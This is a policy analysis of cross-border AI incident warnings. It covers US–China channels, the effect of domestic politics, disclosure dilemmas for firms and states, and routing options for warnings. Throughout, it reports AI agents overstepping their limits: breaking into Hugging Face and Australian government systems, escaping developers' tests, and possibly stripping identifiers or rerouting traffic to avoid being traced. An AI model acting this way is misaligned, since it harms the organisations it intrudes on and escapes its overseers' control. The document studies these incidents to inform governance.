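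Outsiders sometimes detect AI incidents. Hugging Face detected an attack by AI agents but could not tell whose they were, whereas Swedish scientists traced the fallout from Chernobyl to the Soviet Union within hours.

Developers could make their agents easier to trace by having them attach a signed identifier to their internet traffic for victims to look up. An escaped agent might remove the identifier or send its traffic through another service, so traffic without an identifier could still come from a developer's agent. Near misses would still need a different check, such as one by the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

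## Domestic politics and the durability of the arrangements

Domestic politics disrupted two of the older arrangements. The American law on sharing cyber threat information lapsed for a time because of a senator's dispute with officials over social media, and a new president withdrew the United States from the World Health Organization. An AI agreement could fail in the same way even if the diplomats who negotiated it still supported it.

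### The two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and must also win approval at home for the result. He used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements that a home audience would accept. The two sides can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

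Suppose the United States and China are deciding how much detail an incident warning should contain, on a scale from 0 (only that something happened) to 10 (the agent's full logs). In this invented example, the American side would accept anything up to 4, and the Chinese side thinks a warning is worth having only at 3 or above, so they can agree on anything from 3 to 4. If a spying scandal then lowers the American limit to 2, no level is acceptable to both sides, even though neither negotiator's own views have changed.

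Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can help a negotiator. An American official's refusal to discuss chips is more convincing if Congress would plainly reject any concession on them.

Putnam counted as domestic approval any decision a country needs to make to endorse or carry out an agreement, whether or not it involves a vote. He therefore distinguished a government that chooses to break an agreement from one that cannot get its own side to carry it out. No legislature has to ratify the US–China incident channel, but officials and companies on both sides would have to cooperate every time an incident occurred.

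President Trump could end the US-China AI dialogue more easily than anyone else in Washington. Scott Bessent said he had set it up "at President Donald Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Congress could withhold funding or pass laws that provoke China into leaving. The intelligence agencies could argue that a warning would reveal too much, and developers could keep an incident to themselves.

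In China, no opposition party or independent legislature can overturn a decision by Xi Jinping, but other institutions could still obstruct it. Asia Society warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the bodies that matter most. The commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks, but they cannot direct the armed forces, the security services or the economic planners. Any of those three could withhold the facts needed for a warning.

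### The legal basis

The main cases only loosely fit the pattern one might expect, in which laws and treaties last longest, followed by agreements between agencies and then by leaders' promises, which are quick to make and easy to abandon.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Main strain | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue in Geneva | Leaders' promise | New US president | Lapsed after one meeting |
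| US–China incident channel | Leaders' promise | New chip controls, US midterms | Agreed in September 2026, not known to have opened |
| British and American institutes' joint work | Memorandum | New governing parties in both countries | Continued on methods |
| US institute's agreements with developers | Agency agreements | New US president | Renegotiated, then extended to more companies |
| EU incident reports | Statute | US criticism of EU digital rules | In force |
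| US cyber-sharing law | Statute with an expiry date | Dispute in the Senate | Lapsed twice, then renewed |
| Nuclear accident convention | Treaty | Unexplained radioactive release in 2017 | In force since 1986 |
| International Health Regulations | Binding international rules | COVID-19, US withdrawal from the WHO | In force for nearly every country |

The Geneva dialogue and the nuclear convention fit the expected pattern. The British and American institutes are an exception, because they kept working together even though their memorandum is subordinate to national law. The cyber-sharing law is the opposite exception, a statute that lapsed even though both parties supported it.

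Whether an arrangement continues when nobody acts may matter more than its legal form. The cyber-sharing law needed a new majority each time it was about to expire, so one determined opponent could hold it up. The memorandum continued unless somebody cancelled it. The incident channel has no published expiry date, which should help it last. But it also has no publicly known office, staff or budget, so it could lapse because nobody built it.

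Congress could reduce that risk. *Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, suggests that lawmakers could use a defence bill or conditions on funding to make the administration hold AI talks with China. A law could also create an office to run the channel and require it to report to Congress. But the law could not make China respond, and Trump could veto it.

### Changes of government

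Neither the Geneva dialogue nor the State Department post that helped run it survived the change of president. Asia Society mainly blames the decision to have diplomats and National Security Council (NSC) officials run the talks instead of institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, described the American delegation as a team of technical experts. Both accounts could be right if the delegates knew the subject but worked in offices that a new president could easily clear out.

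The American testing institute had a permanent home in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it and rewrote its purposes, but kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed agreements with three more companies. Evidently, a new government can keep the arrangements it inherits if they serve its own purposes.

### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They took at least 256 of the 435 House seats and at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Business Times' *Trump, weakened by midterms, needs a win when he meets Xi* (2026).

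Some House Democrats had asked for an incident channel before the administration publicly proposed one. On 18 September, 29 of them urged Bessent and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to open a sustained dialogue with China. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists their requests, which included shared red lines and a standing channel for emergencies and reports of "anomalous events". Bessent announced his proposal two days later, although the White House had wanted some kind of channel since the spring.

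Support continued after the election. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans did (DiMolfetta and Robles 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants international guardrails that include China (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*), but he lost his seat in November and will not be in Congress to vote for them.

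The same Congress will probably make the wider relationship harder to manage. The Standard expects incoming committee chairs to seek tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and The Business Times expects more pressure over Taiwan, technology and human rights. Lawmakers in the outgoing Congress already planned to use December's defence bill to tighten oversight of chip licences and close loopholes that allow access through cloud services, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that congressional committees also held hearings early that month on alleged Chinese espionage involving the chipmaker Nvidia. China has denied any involvement.

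Congress has limited control over the channel itself. *A Political Shakeup* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, explains that Democrats will gain power over spending, nominations and investigations. But they could need the votes of as many as 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Christopher Hodge, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in *Trump is still in charge, but Democrats gain leverage* (2026), argues that power over trade and foreign policy remains concentrated in the executive branch.

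Investigations into Bessent's Treasury could have a less direct effect. Democrats are preparing them, according to a Politico report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep* (2026). The investigations concern domestic matters such as the tax service, but they would take up the time of a department that already has few people working on AI.

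China responded cautiously to the result. Its Foreign Ministry called the elections an internal American matter and said it wanted both countries to carry out what their leaders had agreed, according to Gândul's *China își menține încrederea în Trump*, a Romanian account of a Bloomberg report. A senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington said his colleagues would meet newly elected members of both parties.

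The Business Times reports that Chinese analysts were also asking what a weakened Trump could still deliver without Congress, and that officials in Beijing knew his successor might be tougher. A simple warning channel may be among the easier things for him to deliver, since he can order agencies to run it without a new law. The channel will face a harder test when he leaves office in January 2029.

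### Rivalry and capacity among agencies

Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions: testing models, assessing threats to national security, judging the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and authorising decisions at the top. Neither government has an institution that performs all five. Asia Society calls the central problem an expertise-authority gap, because the officials who understand the models best often cannot make decisions about them.

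Several American agencies also want to lead. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has made a bid to take charge of frontier models, although its normal work is coordinating cybersecurity policy. The NSA has more technical expertise and influence, but it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. That makes it an awkward partner in a dialogue with China, and Asia Society doubts it should take part in the early rounds. The State Department's arms control bureau has experience preventing escalation, but its methods may not suit a commercial technology.

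The testing institute has the expertise but little protection from political disputes. In April 2026, the White House forced out the institute's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

Yet the institute's agreements with developers grew during this turmoil. It announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, less than two weeks after reports of Burns's removal. The institute's weak authority and change of leader did not deter developers, perhaps because they wanted help with testing or good relations with the administration.

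The Treasury, like the Commerce Department, has supported chip restrictions. It and the State Department helped draft the latest ones, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), although Alicia Garcia Herrero, another economist at Natixis, said that Chinese officials blamed them on divisions in the administration. Bessent, China's main contact on AI incidents, was pressing for the controls that China most wanted to stop. He had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports.

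In Beijing, Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the talks, but other vice-premiers oversee science policy and the industrial base. Asia Society attributes this partly to Xi, who has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders. The Commerce Ministry has some power through its own export controls, though the economic planning commission can step in on sensitive cases. China also lacks a close equivalent of the American testing institute. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that does not itself test models.

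Bessent and He agreed to a channel in September despite these gaps. The gaps are more likely to cause trouble once a warning arrives and someone has to judge what it means, find the responsible company and approve a reply. Asia Society expects the two governments will need at least one to two years to build a layered set of technical and political contacts.

### Disputes over chips, trade and copied models

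The Geneva talks are the clearest case of another dispute displacing AI safety, since the Chinese delegation soon turned to chip controls. In September 2026 the United States and China kept chips off the agenda but discussed AI during wider economic talks, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Trouble in the economic talks could therefore still interrupt the discussions on AI.

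This connection can also help because, as Putnam observed, a package covering several issues can win approval at home when its parts could not separately. Lower tariffs gave Chinese officials a reason to accept talks that left out chips, and both governments now have more to lose from a breakdown.

So far, the channel has survived disputes that might have ended it. US agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models on 8 September, and China agreed to the channel less than three weeks later. The November chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

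China also had other ways to retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November. Withholding these minerals would hurt American industry far more than closing a channel that was not known to have carried any messages. Threatening to close the channel would be more effective if the channel became useful.

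### Public alarm

The break-ins of 2026 alarmed politicians and seem to have prompted work on new rules, but by early December neither the FRONTIER Act nor Australia's promised reporting law had passed.

Voters' views on sharing information with China are hard to establish, because there seems to be no published poll on whether Americans want their government to warn China about AI incidents. In an NBC News exit poll, 43% of respondents said they had voted partly to oppose Trump, which could reflect almost anything he had done. Voters also restricted or banned data centres in 46 of 47 local ballots with a declared result, according to The Standard, which attributes this to concerns about electricity, water and land.

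In the Chatham House study *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that crises make agreement possible. They consider binding cooperation on frontier AI close to impossible in normal conditions, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. A crisis leaves less time for decisions, weakens the people who would usually block them and makes cooperation look like a solution. In Putnam's terms, it enlarges both countries' win-sets, meaning the range of agreements each could get approved at home.

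The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, prompted governments to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities. Wilkinson and colleagues, whose examples include both cases, find that such reforms work best when governments can build on existing institutions and expertise. They therefore recommend drafting agreements before a crisis and giving AI institutes a formal role in responding to one.

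The study appeared in March, before the year's main incidents. Six months later, the United States and China agreed to a channel, although no catastrophe had occurred. This suggests that a serious scare can sometimes be enough, but it does not refute the argument, which allows for limited cooperation on narrow subjects. The choice of historical cases somewhat favours the argument, because people remember crises that changed the rules better than those that changed nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues do include COVID-19 as a cautionary case, however, and accept that crises do not reliably produce good rules.

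A more serious objection is that a crisis makes admitting fault politically riskier. An American president facing a hostile Congress might worry that its members would use a frank warning to Beijing as evidence at a hearing.

The same crisis may help governments agree on rules for the next incident while making them less honest about the current one. The Soviet leadership first hid the Chernobyl accident and then, within weeks, called for an international warning system. This is a good reason to settle the channel's procedures before either side has a serious incident to disclose.

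### Whether obscurity protects an arrangement

Narrow technical exchanges may outlast political change because few people notice them. Hardly any voters know that British and American testers co-wrote a paper on analysing agents' logs, and no politician would gain much by attacking it. The international network of institutes likewise kept all its members when it changed its name.

Obscurity protected the work less once it involved something valuable. When British testers wanted the newest American models, the White House noticed and asked developers to withhold them. An obscure arrangement may also have few defenders. The US government's automated exchange of cyber threat information lost most of its participants even while the law behind it was in force.

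A government may even stop a technical exchange to make a political point. The US–China talks on safety at sea, which Godek and Elmgren use as a model for AI, are among the narrowest and most practical forms of military diplomacy. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

An incident channel would be especially hard to keep out of public view, because officials would need it most when an incident was already in the news. Routine contact between specialists could draw less attention. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity for presidents to stop intervening in every dispute.

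### How much the cases can show

Eight cases are too few to show which factor matters most. Even if each of the five factors were either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways. The factors also tend to occur together. The Geneva dialogue depended on a leader's promise, became linked to the issue of chips and had no permanent institution, and then a new president took office. Any of these could explain why it lapsed.

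It is also hard to say what counts as lasting. The incident channel is about ten weeks old and may never have carried a message, while the nuclear convention has had four decades in which it could have failed. The comparison also leaves out secret exchanges and agreements that negotiators considered and dropped.

British access to American models comes closest to a controlled comparison. Between September and October 2026, UK AISI's agreements with developers stayed voluntary and the same governments remained in office, but the White House's position changed. The institute apparently lost early access to new models when the White House asked developers to withhold them, and regained it when the White House dropped the request. This is fairly good evidence that voluntary access depends on the consent of the developer's home government, though Anthropic has not confirmed why it withheld Mythos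 5.1.

The expiry of the US–China trade truce on 10 January could provide a similar test of whether the AI talks depend on trade relations. If the truce collapsed and the talks continued, the link would look weaker than many people fear. If both stopped, trade would be the obvious explanation, but the change could also be due to the new Congress, which will have taken office by then.

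## How supply by firms differs from supply by states

Most information about AI incidents comes from companies, whereas the older agreements on nuclear accidents and disease rely on governments. Companies have different reasons for staying silent than governments do, and governments have different ways of putting pressure on companies than on each other.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares the two kinds of supplier, with one case in each cell.

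| Question | A firm supplies the information | A state supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| What does it know first? | What its own agents did. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did. | What happens on its territory. Chinese officials knew about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan before the WHO did. |
| Why might it stay silent? | Cost, embarrassment or uncertainty. OpenAI says it wanted more facts before it wrote to Australia. | To protect its sources. The US at first kept intelligence on Yugoslav war crimes from the tribunal trying them. |
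| Who can compel it? | Governments where it is based or sells. The EU's AI Office sent developers formal requests in August 2026. | Usually nobody. Russia denied that an accident at Mayak had caused the ruthenium cloud of 2017. |
| Who can check it? | The victim, in part. Services Australia compared OpenAI's account with its own logs. | Other states with instruments. Swedish scientists traced the Chernobyl fallout to the Soviet Union. |
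| How can it withdraw? | By not sending the next item. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. | By leaving the agreement. The US left the WHO in January 2026. |
| What may the recipient do with the information? | What a statute or contract allows. US states may not use cyber threat data shared under the 2015 Act to regulate a company's lawful activities. | What the agreement allows. The IAEA used American intelligence to insist on visiting more sites in Iran. |

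Governments can compel firms more easily than they can compel one another, because a firm has staff, assets and customers within some government's reach. But a firm's account is often harder to check. OpenAI's email to Services Australia said the model had read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The agency could look for those actions in its logs, but the logs would not have shown the agent's earlier failed attempt, reported by Information Age, to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

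Firms can also withdraw faster than states and with less notice. The United States gave a year's public notice before leaving the WHO. A developer can stop volunteering reports without announcing it, and outsiders may then assume that it has had no incidents.

### Disclosure dilemmas

States and firms sometimes withhold information even when they want others to act on it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). It arises when a supplier would gain by revealing what it knows about a breach of international rules, usually by incriminating a rival or clearing its own name, but wide publication would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the supplier.

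For states, the sensitive material is mostly intelligence. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. The photographs alerted Serbian leaders, who had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

The sensitive information that firms hold is commercial data such as costs, designs and customer lists. In an early draft of their book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson describe a dispute between South Korea and the European Union over shipbuilding. South Korea refused to reveal what its shipbuilders paid for their inputs, saying that competitors could use the figures. The EU could not tell whether this was the real reason or whether the figures would have proved the EU's case.

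Removing the sensitive parts often doesn't solve the problem, because those parts make the claim useful and believable. For instance, a claim that an agent broke in by accident is hard to believe without the agent's logs.

Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body receive the material in confidence. Its experts would check it against other evidence, then publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, including more closed hearings. The United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader.

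Carnegie and Carson studied information supplied by both states and firms. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In *International Trade*, a chapter of their 2020 book, they found that new safeguards at the World Trade Organization led to more sharing of sensitive commercial information. Trade cooperation also increased in the industries where such information matters.

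These studies compare periods before and after a reform, so other changes could explain part of the effect. The IAEA began accepting intelligence from its members in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and as the Cold War was ending. Both events could have made governments more willing to cooperate, regardless of the agency's secrecy rules. But the similar result at a very different organisation makes the theory more credible.

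Confidential bodies also have drawbacks. A supplier can choose which cases to report, and outsiders cannot see what it left out. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a book review, explains that the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and that the agency has therefore looked harder at countries such as Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, writes that sharing intelligence is risky both for the agencies that supply it and for the organisations that receive it, but still considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

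States may have another reason for silence. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because it shows how common violations are and makes them look more threatening to other states. If China learned that agents often escaped from American developers' tests, for instance, it might decide that its own restraint was pointless. A private warning would carry less of this risk than a public one, though China would still learn about the escape.

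### Whether an AI body could play this role

The theory fits AI information that incriminates others much better than information that incriminates the developer. A developer that discovers a criminal group using its model might share the evidence if a trusted body kept the developer's detection methods secret. But the agent break-ins of 2026 mainly incriminated the developers themselves. Carnegie and Carson see no dilemma in such cases, because a supplier that gains nothing by speaking stays silent. Confidentiality would make an admission less damaging to the developer but wouldn't give it a reason to make one.

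Firms and states can both gain a reason to explain an incident once the victim has noticed it. If China found an American developer's AI agent in a hospital network and suspected espionage, both the developer and the US government would want to show that it was an accident. The developer could give its logs to a body that both countries trusted. The body's experts could tell China whether the logs supported the explanation, without revealing details of how the agent worked.

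No existing organisation seems ready for this. The EU's AI Office already receives confidential reports and can demand answers from developers, but it can also fine them, and the United States and China would probably not regard it as neutral. The network of national AI institutes has the technical skill, but its members belong to governments and China is not among them. American developers are unlikely to send logs to the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Frontier Model Forum has confidentiality rules, but it would be judging the companies that run it.

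Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a leading role for UK AISI during a trip to the United Nations in September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In the same week, news broke that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". An institute that needs American consent to see American models would struggle to persuade China that it is independent.

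A new body could be small. Carnegie and Carson argue that small organisations with a narrow purpose leak less than big ones, and that most already employ the experts they need. An official at one organisation told them that members expected a few governments to hack its systems, but still found it useful because others could not get in. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer would gain nothing if those few governments included the one that the secrecy was meant to keep out.

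The quantity of evidence is another difficulty. OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search its own records for incidents, according to Information Age. A small secretariat could examine only the extracts that a developer selected, so it could confirm that they supported the developer's account but not that they were complete. Because an international body has no territory, it has little power to make a company hand over the rest and would need the company's home state to do so.

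### When disclosure costs less than silence

Suppose a developer has had an incident that nobody else has noticed, and it cares only about minimizing its expected loss. It will disclose the incident only if the chance of discovery is greater than the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from being found out. If it would lose 10 units by disclosing and 40 by being found out, the chance of discovery must be above 25%.

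Liability protection, which Congress gave in 2015 to companies that share information about cyber threats, reduces what a firm loses by disclosing. If that loss fell from 10 to 4 and the loss from being caught stayed at 40, a firm would do better to disclose whenever its chance of being caught exceeded 4 divided by 40, or 10%, down from 25%. A government could reach the same 10% threshold by leaving the loss from disclosing at 10 and raising the loss from being caught to 100.

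The protection has to exclude companies that hide incidents. If it also reduced their loss from being caught from 40 to 16, the threshold would rise back to 25% (4/16). Protection under American law might also do little for a developer that mainly fears a lawsuit or fine in the victim's country.

The model leaves out a good deal. A developer does not know the chance of discovery, and that chance can change. The Hugging Face attack led companies to search their old records, which made earlier incidents more likely to be discovered. Developers can also disclose only part of what happened or delay disclosure, and delay is often more tempting than permanent silence. Some staff will insist on telling the victim whatever the consequences, or will tell a journalist.

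A developer deciding whether to disclose an incident does not count the harm to the victim. A breach that costs a hospital millions could look minor to the developer if the hospital were unlikely to discover the cause. This is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose, since protection alone only reduces what developers lose by disclosing.

### Two routes for a warning

A developer that is willing to share a warning still has to get it to the affected country. Suppose the developer detects 80% of incidents and reports 70% of those to its home state, which passes on half of the reports. The developer could also write directly to the affected country; suppose it does so for 60% of the incidents it detects.

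| Route | Calculation | Chance that a warning arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Through the home state | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 28% |
| Direct | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Both routes | 0.8 × (1 − 0.65 × 0.4) | About 59% |

In the last row, 0.65 is the chance that the home-state route fails after detection, and 0.4 is the chance that the direct route fails. A law requiring the developer to report every incident it detects to its home state would raise the home-state route's chance of success from 28% to 40%, which is still lower than the direct route's. Without such a law, the home state would have to pass on about 86% of the reports it received to match the direct route. Improving either route could not raise the total above 80%, because the developer misses one incident in five.

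The 59% figure holds only if, once the developer has detected an incident, success on one route does not affect the chance of success on the other. But a company embarrassed by an incident may hide it from everybody. Suppose instead that the developer tells its home state about every incident it reports directly, plus another 10% of those it detects. The warning then arrives 52% of the time (0.8 × (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5)). The second route adds only four percentage points because it mostly repeats warnings that also arrive directly.

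The model also does not include time, and a warning in it succeeds once it arrives. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would count as a success, even though it went unread at first. Six days after the email, the Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's local team and helped to arrange a call, set for six days later, with the company's security staff in San Francisco. A warning sent through the home state might have arrived later but reached the right people sooner.

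### Conflicts special to firms

A company's managers have duties to its investors, who may lose money when the company admits a failure. Carnegie and Carson point out that publishing a bank's loans can frighten investors even if the bank is healthy, because outsiders find the data hard to interpret. Incident reports are also hard to interpret. A developer that reports 20 escapes may be careless or may have searched its records more thoroughly than its competitors.

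A company that privately warns foreign officials can also give them information relevant to its value before its investors have it. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that it tell everyone at once, which usually means waiting until it has a statement ready.

A foreign government may buy from a developer, host its investments and regulate it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Australia's government wanted American AI companies to invest in research there while its task force was investigating OpenAI. AI companies wanted Australia to relax its copyright laws so that they could train models on books and music, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

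Because of these interests, a developer that wants a favourable decision from a government might disclose a breach early to win trust, or stay quiet until it has the decision. A government that wants investment might treat the company more leniently than the breach warrants. There is no public evidence that such interests affected the Medicare case. Unlike these developers, a state that warns another about a reactor accident seldom has to consider how the warning will affect its sales there.

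The home state may also object to disclosure. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to keep new models from UK AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, describes the developers' choice between withholding the models from one of the world's best-funded government testers and risking the White House's displeasure. A request has no legal force, but a company that needs licences and contracts from the same government has reason to treat it almost as an order.

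In June the government had gone further and used export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend two models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls on a specific frontier model. The order concerned access to the models and did not clearly forbid a written warning about an incident. But such an order also covers a developer's foreign employees. A company investigating a break-in by an agent built on a restricted model might therefore have to deny some of its own engineers access to the model. It might also hesitate to send the victim logs that contain working attack code.

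### The case for direct notice

A developer that writes directly to the victim saves time and can answer technical questions itself. KBC reports that by October OpenAI was monitoring training in real time, and that it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Direct contact also works when the two governments are barely speaking, and no official in the developer's home country can delay the message for political reasons.

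If an escaped AI agent had found an unknown flaw in a foreign government's software, an intelligence agency might want to keep the flaw secret and use it. If the firm sent its report only to its home state, the agency would have a chance to object before that government heard anything.

The main weakness is that developers don't always know whom to tell. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that his colleagues had thought of the Medicare breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A published list of national contact points would largely solve this and help officials tell a genuine warning from a hoax.

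### The case for routing through the home state

Governments have secure lines, duty officers and some knowledge of how other governments work. They can combine reports from several developers and notice a common cause. OpenAI can explain that its engineers did not order an intrusion, but only the US government can assure China that US intelligence services did not order it either. China might doubt the assurance, but it would have more reason to worry if only OpenAI had offered one.

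Sending information through its own government also protects a developer when the recipient is a rival state. An American company that sent details of its model's hacking abilities to a Chinese ministry would face questions in Congress and might break export law. If the government sent the details instead, officials would take responsibility for what the message revealed.

But the home state can be as selective as the company. American intelligence has drawn more attention to Iran's nuclear sites than to Pakistan's, and a government might likewise warn its allies about an escaped agent but not its rivals. The victim may never learn that the home state had the report.

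A good arrangement between friendly countries would have the developer send a short notice directly to the victim and copy both governments. The notice could list the affected system, the time of the intrusion, the traces to look for and a person to call. The governments could then exchange anything more sensitive. The victim would not have to wait for a complete investigation, and if one office overlooked the email, another could still act.

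Between the United States and China, the first warning would probably have to go through the governments, where an official could delay it. The home state could be given a fixed limit, perhaps 24 hours, to forward the warning or record a reason for refusing. This would make delays easier to trace afterwards. The limit would bind a government only as far as its own law allowed someone, such as a court or a congressional committee, to inspect those records.
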